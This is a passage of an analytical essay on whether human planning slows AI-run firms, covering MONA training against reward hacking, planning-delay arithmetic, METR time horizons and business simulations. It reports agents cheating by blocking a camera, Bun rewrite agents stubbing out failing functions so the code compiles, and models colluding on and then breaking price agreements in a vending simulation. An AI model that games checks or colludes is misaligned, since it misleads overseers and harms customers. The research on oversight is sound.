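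The burden on developers also depends on what the AI is for. Lindner pointed out that developers who train chatbots on human ratings typically reward one reply at a time, which is already close to MONA. The added burden would come mainly with agents that work alone for long stretches. He suggested letting such an agent work for about an hour and then judging whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. That might require eight judgements in a working day instead of one, and the overseer would have to look ahead each time.

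The obvious way to save time is to have people rate a sample of actions and train a model to predict the rest. If people rated one decision in a thousand, the 333,000 hours in the example would fall to 333. The AI would then learn from a model of the overseer's judgement, and would miss any foresight the model failed to capture.

### A test with learned forecasts

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Nathan Heath (2026) tried this on the grid with the camera. He began with DeepMind's released results for ordinary reinforcement learning and for MONA with ideal forecasts taken from a known solution to the task. He then replaced the ideal forecasts with two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The agent's reward was the first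 probability minus the second.

| Training | Training steps | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (DeepMind's data) | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal forecasts (DeepMind's data) | About 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The difference between 99.9 and 11.9 per cent in the last column can't be attributed to imperfect oversight, because the training budgets were so different. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, and his best run had about a 650th of the training behind DeepMind's figures. An agent stopped that early might do badly regardless of its forecasts. Most of his results also came from single runs, which can vary a good deal.

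The zero for cheating is also weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His learned forecasts may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. With a million steps, it might learn the task properly, or it might exploit errors in the forecasts and start blocking the camera again. Only the first two rows compare agents with similar training, and they show that the tax can be close to zero when the overseer's forecasts are ideal. A developer would want to know how quickly the tax grows as the forecasts get worse.

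### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues accept that training with MONA will often lose some capability. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which they say would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA because its foresight surprised even experts. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reinforce the move because it helped to win games, whether or not anyone understood it, while MONA reinforces only what the overseer expects to help.

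In Go, losing strategies that humans don't understand is a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is still legitimate. In most other work, when a strategy nobody understands scores highly, the AI may have discovered something brilliant or found a flaw in how people measure success, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA keeps the AI from learning either kind of strategy, so avoiding the harmful ones means losing the brilliant ones too. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how common each kind is and how much damage the harmful ones could do.

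Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was not worth the lost capability for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to monitor for cheating and correct any they found, and to keep MONA for cases where even a few hidden failures would be intolerable, or for future systems whose cheating people could no longer detect. Apart from those special cases, a developer who followed this advice would lose no capability until people could no longer detect its systems' cheating. By then its overseers would probably also be missing more of the AI's best ideas, so most of the capability loss would come at about the time it was largest.

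Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was out of reach. He thought a good amateur would not have rated it highly, but a top professional in March 2016 might have. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate such a move before rating it. But Filan acknowledged that the people watching did not see why it was the best move, which could be enough to keep a MONA agent from playing it. The agent learns to take the action with the highest rating, so if an overseer finds Move 37 interesting but prefers a conventional move, the agent will learn to play the conventional one.

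Filan's proposal to train a Go program on an amateur's judgement would make this disagreement measurable. The amateur would be about 5-dan, which is good but far below professional strength. An online Go program of the same strength could supply the judgements, so no person would need to rate millions of positions. The trained program could then play the amateur, to show how far it had surpassed its overseer, and a program trained on winning, to show how far it fell short. Winning at Go can't be faked, so the shortfall would be a real loss of capability, whereas in the coding task it was points that a rival had earned by cheating.

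The experiment could also test whether some look-ahead makes up for a weak judge. Because some of the AI's opening moves make sense to people only about ten moves later, Filan suggested letting the amateur's stand-in play out some continuations before rating a move. Repeating the training with zero, five and ten moves of look-ahead would show how much strength the extra foresight adds. Lindner thought this kind of judgement might be enough to train a significantly superhuman player, although some exceptional moves would stay out of reach. He said open-source versions of AlphaGo now make such training much easier, but Filan warned that it still needs a lot of computing power and suggested that volunteers might donate it.

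## How much time human planning adds

An overseer who could forecast as well as any AI might still slow her firm down, because the AI would have to wait while she decided. Writers who expect human-planned systems to fall behind often cite high-frequency trading, where even a second's thought takes far longer than the trade. A hearing-aid launch has weeks or months of work between big decisions, so the same thinking time matters much less. How much human planning slows a firm depends on how long the work takes compared with the planning, and on how often somebody has to plan again.

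### Taking turns

Suppose a project runs in cycles. Somebody plans a piece of work, the AI carries it out, and the results feed into the next plan. Let *h* be the hours a person needs to plan one cycle, *p* the hours an AI would need, and *e* the hours of execution, which are the same either way. A cycle takes *h* + *e* hours with a human planner and *p* + *e* with an AI planner, so the human-planned system is slower by a factor of

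(*h* + *e*)/(*p* + *e*)

Say the product director takes eight hours to plan a cycle and an autonomous planner takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours. The last column of the table gives the factor if she plans each cycle while the previous one is still running.

| Execution per cycle | Cycle with the director | Cycle with the AI planner | Slower by a factor of | With overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 208 hours | 200.1 hours | 1.04 | 1 |
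| 40 hours | 48 hours | 40.1 hours | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 10 hours | 2.1 hours | 4.8 | 4 |

If planning and execution don't overlap, the director adds 7.9 hours to every planning cycle. A two-year launch with quarterly planning needs eight plans and loses about eight working days. If the market changes so fast that she has to replan every week, the launch loses about 820 hours, or nearly five working months. To keep the delay below 10 per cent, each plan has to last for about 79 hours of execution, roughly ten times as long as it took to make.

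Faster execution widens the gap. If better AI tools cut a 40-hour piece of work to two hours, the director's cycle falls from 48 hours to 10, while her rival's falls from about 40 hours to about two. Her cycle used to take 20 per cent longer than her rival's and now takes almost five times as long. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law, which Branwen used to show that a slow human stage limits a firm's own top speed. As execution time approaches zero, the ratio of her cycle time to her rival's approaches a limit of *h*/*p*, which is 80 in this example.

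These are clock hours, and the director doesn't work at night. If a cycle ends at five in the afternoon, she finishes the next plan at five the following day, which makes *h* 24 instead of 8. The factor then rises from 1.2 to 1.6 for 40 hours of execution, and from 4.8 to 12.4 for two hours. But an AI planner might need more than six minutes if it runs long simulations before choosing. If it took four hours, the director's factor for two hours of execution would fall from 4.8 to 1.7.

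She can avoid much of the delay by planning the next cycle during the current one. The slower activity then sets the pace, and the factor becomes

max(*h*, *e*)/max(*p*, *e*)

A human planner who takes eight hours per plan can write the next one while the AI carries out the current one. If execution takes 40 hours, she finishes long before the AI needs the next plan, so her planning adds no delay. If execution takes two hours, the AI has to wait another six for her, and her firm is still four times slower than one whose AI plans for itself almost instantly.

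This assumes that she can make the next plan before she sees the current cycle's results. She can choose clinics while the AI tests chips, but she needs the test results to choose the chip. If a quarter of the planning has to wait for results, the factor is about 1.05 for a 40-hour cycle and still almost 4 for a two-hour cycle. She could also prepare for several results. Three full plans, one for each way the chip tests might turn out, would take 24 hours and fit easily into a 40-hour cycle. But a fast rival gains most when something happens that she has no plan for, such as the chip maker going bankrupt, because everyone then has to wait for her to make one.

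The formulas assume that both planners produce equally good plans, which they may not. The formulas also treat the length of a cycle as given, although it depends partly on how much work an AI can do before somebody has to direct it again.

### How much work fits between plans

The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR hired skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. It gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

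In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. This is a lower bound because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. The technology writer Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model's horizon was about four hours at 80 per cent reliability.

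Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the model as able to "work for" at least 16 hours, a common misreading of the result. The 16 hours are the time a person would need. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent is four times faster, it finishes a 16-hour task in four hours, and a director who spends eight hours planning each such task is 2.9 times slower than an AI planner.

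Suppose the horizon then doubles, while the agent's speed stays the same. The director can now assign 32-hour tasks that run for eight hours, and the factor falls to 2.0. After another doubling it falls to 1.5. Faster agents therefore make her delay a larger share of the total time, while more capable ones need her less often. But they need her less often partly because she has handed some of the planning to them. A task that would take a person two months includes many choices about what to do next, and whoever assigns it leaves those choices to the agent.

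The horizon is also a rough estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person normally differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the 16-hour task, the figure for the director's planning would then be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3.

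A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete measured in human time, doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AIs hardly changed between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Extending an old trend through every range is therefore not a reliable way to predict when an AI will be able to work for a month without a new plan.

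METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR's newer evaluations, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI models remained weaker where the work needed judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. An overseer may have to return to that kind of work sooner than expected from the headline number.

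Naam argues that the difference is enormous in practice. From data released by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that would take a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. An agent working four times faster than a person would finish a 16-minute task in four minutes, so even two minutes of human direction before each task would make the work take 1.5 times as long. But most of that direction would concern the task itself, and very little would count as long-range planning.

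### AI research under human direction

Companies that build AI have better data than most on how people and agents share a long project. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This is close to the arrangement where the director writes the plan and the AI does the tasks.

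By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. By October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the average researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day. A researcher who spent eight hours every day only directing agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

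These agents often needed help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from pointing out a bug to changing the aim of an experiment. OpenAI counted the interventions but didn't time them, so the figure doesn't show how long the agents waited.

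In a second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said agents completed 35 per cent of these tasks on their own in October, up from 13 per cent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23 to 46 per cent. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

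OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories from the research group Epoch AI that run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the total. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A decision that commits a team for six months can fit on one page, while the resulting code may fill thousands. An agent could therefore have a large influence on research priorities while producing little text about them.

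The researchers' own accounts are more informative about who supplied the direction. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

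OpenAI is reporting on itself, and it has reasons to appear both technically advanced and in control. METR, an outside organisation, investigated OpenAI's rival Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants.

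This is the best evidence so far that an organisation can speed up a great deal while people still choose its direction. METR also saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

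In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If everything they do really became 12 times faster, but the whole process of improving models became only 1.9 times faster, then by Amdahl's law the part that didn't speed up would have taken about 48 per cent of the original time.

That calculation gives only a loose upper limit on the time human planning adds. The 12-fold figure comes from personal impressions, the 1.9 is an average over a year in which the models kept improving, and benchmark scores are only a rough measure of research speed. The slow 48 per cent would also include experiments waiting for computing power, which OpenAI names as another limit on its progress. Researchers would have to compare similar laboratories, one where people set the priorities and one where AI does, to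 isolate the time lost to human planning.

### When people become the slowest stage

Code review was the first human stage to become a constraint at Anthropic. As Claude wrote more of the code, human review started to hold up the rest of the work, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewing finished code is different from planning, but the law applies to both. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

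Anthropic has described a future in which people keep control of the direction while AI does most of the work, and it sees itself as on that path. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At 10,000, each person would have less than five minutes to direct what now takes someone a full day, and at 100,000, about 29 seconds. People could keep up only by making very broad plans that rarely needed changing and leaving everything else to the AI.

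Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. He estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an insider's account of his employer's product.

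Sumner himself decided to replace all the code at once instead of gradually, and to have the new version follow the old one closely, leaving improvements for later. Before any agent wrote code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Bun's typical patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, other agents criticised the results, and Sumner read them over. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

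Eleven days of continuous work is 264 hours. If Sumner's planning took three hours and an AI would have needed 0.1, his planning made the project about 1 per cent slower. Even if he spent eight hours on it, including the reading and the two large decisions, the figure would be 3 per cent. His post is unusual in timing any of the planning separately from the rest of the work.

After planning at the start, he watched the output for most of the 11 days and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents began to interfere with one another's files, and he had them stop using the commands that caused it. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins. He added a rule against elaborate workarounds, and the problem ended within a few hours. Most of this supervision happened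 while the agents were working, so it took a lot of his time but added much less to the schedule.

Sumner also kept human code review from becoming the bottleneck it had been elsewhere at Anthropic. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than he could read. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change for faults, and the program then had to pass an existing test suite with about a million checks. Sumner sped up the project by giving code review to AI, and a firm whose director is the slowest stage could be tempted to give planning to AI too.

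The Bun project was also unusually easy to plan. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and running the tests could show within hours whether it did. Sumner had translated a large program between languages before. The hearing-aid firm has no finished example of its new product to copy, and it can't test each evening whether customers will like it. Its director would probably need more than three hours, and she would have to revisit her decisions as she learned more.

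Speed may have helped Sumner avoid replanning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a conventional rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, because developers keep adding features to the old program and the team has to add each of them to the new one. Very little had time to change in Sumner's 11 days. Faster execution makes each planning session a larger share of a project, but it can also reduce the number of sessions. A hearing-aid launch that took six months instead of two years would leave less time for suppliers to fail or competitors to change their prices, so the director would have fewer reasons to replan.

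## Whether AI systems plan better than people over long horizons

The formulas for delay treated human and AI plans as equally good. If an AI plans better than the product director does with AI help, leaving the planning to her makes her firm's plans worse as well as later, but if she plans better, the delay may be worth it. The evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, simulated companies, a few real shops and AI research projects, and each covers only part of a planner's job.

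### Predicting events

Plans depend on forecasts. The director can't sensibly choose a chip maker without some idea of what chips will cost next year, so an AI that forecasts better than she does starts with an advantage in planning.

On ordinary questions about the news, AI has recently caught up with very good human forecasters. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professionals still beat AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters, the people with the best records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

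These comparisons are less strict than they sound. The July finding rests on the ForecastBench benchmark, where the typical superforecaster still ranked first, though the lead over several AIs was not statistically significant. The human panel last answered questions in 2024, and the AIs were tested on different ones, as the forecasting company Lightning Rod acknowledges in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes recent tournament wins as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. But it also says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week.

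The horizons tested are also short. Metaculus ran a tournament in spring 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all to be settled between January and May. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which predates language models, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, an advantage of about 240 days. Even 300 days is less than half the length of the two-year launch.

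Nobody knows yet whether AI can forecast much further ahead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In about five minutes, the system put the probability at 7 per cent, citing the hundreds of viruses involved and the slow approval of new treatments. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for years.

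Developers can test an AI's two-year forecasts without waiting two years by giving it only old information and having it predict events that have already happened. The test works only if the AI knows nothing about the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published comparisons, casts doubt on claims of human-level forecasting based on such tests, because many of the studies report that later information leaked in.

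A planner also has to predict what would happen under each option. The director needs to know how many hearing aids the firm would sell through clinics and how many online. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on "if" questions of this kind about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts there thought AI had since improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

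Even an accurate answer to an "if" question can mislead someone choosing a sales channel. Firms that sell through clinics may sell more because they had better products to begin with, in which case switching to clinics would not help. A forecaster can win the Metaculus Cup without working out whether the clinics or the products explain the higher sales, but the person choosing the channel needs to know.

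### Running a simulated company

In 2026, three groups of researchers put language models in charge of simulated businesses and compared them with a fixed set of rules. In June, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a software start-up with $1 million in cash. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers, whose satisfaction they had to infer from cancellations and complaints.

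The second test, *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026), had eight firms, each run by a different model, compete for the same customers. In the third, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), each model managed 20 vending machines supplied from one warehouse and paid for every visit to restock them.

| | Software start-up | Eight rival firms | Vending machines |
|---|---|---|---|
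| Simulated days | 500 | 500 | 180 |
| Best AI | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Its result | $12.6 million in cash (best of three runs) | $117,000 gain (average of 24 firms) | 309,000 yuan in net assets (average of three runs) |
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million in cash | $47,000 loss | 211,000 yuan in net assets |
| Models that beat the rules | 0 of 16 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Most of the models did worse than the rules, which work like a crude human-planned system. People wrote the strategy in advance, and a program carried it out with no one to adjust it when conditions changed.

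The rules had an advantage in two of the tests, though. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of theirs in the simulation and reported the best, and Yan and colleagues chose theirs after a search across 75 simulated worlds. A director can't rehearse a real launch that many times. The vending-machine rules are a fairer comparison, because they combined standard inventory formulas with information the models could also see. GPT-6.1 Sol beat them in all three of its runs and increased its net assets by 58 per cent more than the rules did. None of the other models' 12 runs beat the rules.

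The last row of the table does not establish a trend, even though the later tests included newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the first two tests and lost to the fixed rules in one but beat them in the other, so the outcome depends on the rules as well as the model. No people played any of the three simulations. A model that loses to a fixed program is probably a poor manager, but one that wins might still lose to a human director with AI advisers.

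Chen and colleagues loosely estimated that the start-up could have finished with about $2.2 billion, so both the rules and the best AI earned less than 1 per cent of what was possible.

The agents were more erratic than a reader could tell from the averages. In the start-up simulation, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A firm can't launch a product three times and keep the best result, so it would care more about the bankruptcies than about the best run.

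Many of the mistakes had little to do with foresight, including two that an employee with a spreadsheet would have caught. In one of the vending-machine runs that Shi and colleagues examined, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times. One product in the bundle had sold nothing in that period, and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it when the agent ordered another 80. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four places when only three units remained. It corrected the mistake, then made it again five days later.

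The start-up simulation supports the same reading. When Chen and colleagues shortened it from 500 days to 50, every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with, even though the change removed much of the long-range planning. However, 50 days also gives a start-up little time to earn back its costs.

The better agents did show some foresight. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than weaker models, and their notes contained plans for several possible futures. The better agents' strategies also suited the scoring, which counted only cash on the final day. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and then let it fall to zero midway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had wound down its own by day 420. Neither lost marks for this, but a real firm would have had to rebuild its customer base to keep trading after day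 500.

The market with eight firms bears on the fear that one firm with an AI planner could force the rest to copy it. Yan and colleagues replaced one firm's fixed rules with an AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol in charge, that firm did $132,000 better and its rivals did $32,000 worse on average. With GPT-6 Astra, it did $116,000 better and its rivals also did better, by $50,000 each, largely because they spent less. Only Sol put rivals under the kind of pressure that could force them to copy. These figures are averages over three simulated markets, and most effects of one particular model on another were unstable when the researchers repeated the runs.

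### AI against human players

In a Cambridge experiment, 344 people ran a simulated car company between February and July 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). GPT-4o did better than the participants on profit and market share but coped badly with sudden shocks. Because GPT-4o is an older model, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

Each round represented a financial year, which makes this one of the few experiments with decisions on the scale of the hearing-aid launch. But *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024) explains that the researchers compared GPT-4o with only four participants, the two best students and two executives. A virtual board could dismiss players who missed its targets, and heise online's *AI as boss* reports that it fired the executives sooner than the students because the executives fell into the same short-term,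 aggressive style as the AI. The executives' experience evidently didn't help them much, so the game may be a poor test of what makes a good chief executive.

A more recent comparison uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players act as a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next. Deliveries take about two weeks. Players often forget what they have already ordered and order too much, so a small change in demand at the shop can cause a large swing in orders at the factory.

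*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI teams with more than 100 students from 12 classes. The best AI team, built on the small model Qwen-3 4B, averaged costs up to 80 per cent lower than the students' over 30 games. Older models had costs about ten times as high as the students'. Even recent models were unreliable without further training and occasionally placed wild, costly orders.

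The result also depended partly on how people had set up the game. In the best version, the agents shared data through a central coordinator, whereas players of the classic game can't communicate. A fixed budget stopped agents from placing enormous orders when they ran out of stock. A company called Happily got the opposite result in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*. Its team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, each isolated in its own role with no shared data, spent 2.6 times as much as human teams over 32 weeks. That was a single run, but together the two results suggest that coordination between agents can matter more than the strength of the model. The director could set up that coordination without making each order herself.

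### Vending machines and shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, has had agents run businesses in simulation and then in real shops. In the original simulation, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs one vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run shows how a small problem can end a long project. Unable to stock the machine, the agent looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent an email headed "Critical Business Failure Imminent" and announced that it was closing the business. It then protested when the simulation kept charging fees.

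The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, though no person played the full year. Even the best models have earned only a fraction of that amount.

In a competitive version of the vending simulation, reported in August, three models ran rival machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A director who gave an AI full control of pricing would be answerable for any such price agreements.

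In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how an agent would handle weeks of work outside a simulation. The shop lost money in the first trial, in 2025, partly because the agent sold some goods below cost. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year.

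At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires people, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna ordered too many candles, according to the title of an April 2026 Bloomberg story. An agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the Stockholm café it was running, which had no stove. When staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

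The baristas knew things about the café that Mona didn't. But reporters naturally prefer to write about incidents like the exploding eggs rather than sensible orders, and none of the accounts compares the shops with similar ones under human managers. The accounts are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how well agents run the shops.

### Choosing what to research

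Research plans are harder to judge than shop orders, because an experiment can be well executed and still answer the wrong question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' research using two papers that were not yet public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

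The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were close to the human researchers' own. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the problems came from the agents' decisions about direction. On a question about the personalities that language models adopt, one agent set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. On the other question, the other agent tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with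 more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and over about fifteen rounds their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections human experts later made, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of redesigning the experiments.

A human overseer might have made a large difference at this point with very little work, by reading the first rejection and telling the agent to return to the two methods it had dropped. Kirgis and colleagues did not test that, so the size of the benefit is unknown. People also chose both questions, so the experiment tested how agents plan an answer but not whether they can pick a question worth asking.

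Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already settled on their own approach and knew that an AI had written the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same ways in a repeat on one paper, though newer models may do better.

Similar weaknesses appear in business strategy. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tested five small or older models on 13 decisions about moving resources between parts of a company. The models were best at producing plans that satisfied the constraints and worst at judging how bold to be.

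### People and AI planning together

The more relevant comparison for the director is between an AI alone and a person working with one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. It also worked less well for making decisions than for creating content.

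These experiments predate today's agents and used short tasks. But they show a problem with the earlier calculation, in which adding the director's ratings to her helper's raised the correlation with true quality from 0.90 to 0.91. She gets that gain only by giving her own ratings very little weight. If she weights both equally, the correlation falls to 0.85, and she would have done better to follow the helper.

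Now suppose her judgement is nearly as good as the AI's, with a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Weighting the two judgements equally then gives 0.92, better than either alone, provided that their errors are independent. In human-computer chess teams, people likewise added strength only until the programs became too much stronger than they were.

So the value of a human planner depends on how much worse she is than the AI, and that probably varies within a single project. An AI may estimate chip prices much better than she does, while she may be the better judge of whether an experiment is worth continuing or whether a café can cook eggs. She would then do best to accept the AI's chip estimates and make the other decisions herself, but the meta-analysis suggests that people often don't know which judgments to leave to the AI.

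### Long plans and long runs

A test can last 500 days and require very little long-range planning. If each day's choices bring results within the week, the agent has to stay organised and correct its mistakes, but it rarely has to commit to something it can't yet judge. The delay between a choice and its result is therefore a better indication of how much long-range planning a test requires than the length of the test.

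| Test | Time covered | Delay before results | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournaments | Months | Weeks or months, but no plan to carry out | Prediction |
| Twenty vending machines | 180 simulated days | Three days for a delivery | Long execution |
| Beer Game | Simulated weeks | About two weeks for a shipment | Long execution |
| Software start-up | 500 simulated days | Days to weeks for research, weeks for revenue | Long execution, with some planning |
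| Eight rival firms | 500 simulated days | Up to about 150 days for a typical innovation project | Both |
| Car company (2024) | Several simulated years | One year per round | Long-range planning, much simplified |
| AI research projects | Six days | Hours or days | Choice of direction, over a short period |

AI's clearest successes are in the upper rows. Its results are mixed in the market with eight firms and poor in the research projects. The car company case is only weak evidence of an exception because it involved an old AI model and four people.

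All the simulations also make planning easier because someone has already defined the problem. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, points out that executives face shifting problems that nobody has defined for them, often with poor information. The director, for example, has to notice that her rival is courting the clinics before she can plan a response.

None of these experiments had the same agents carry out a person's plan in one run and their own in another, so it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it planned badly or because it lost track of its stock. To make the comparison, a director with AI advisers could write a strategy for the simulated start-up, revise it once a quarter and leave the rest to an agent, while a second copy of the agent planned for itself. The computing would be cheap, since Claude Fable 5's best run cost about $265.

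## Whether companies are handing planning to AI

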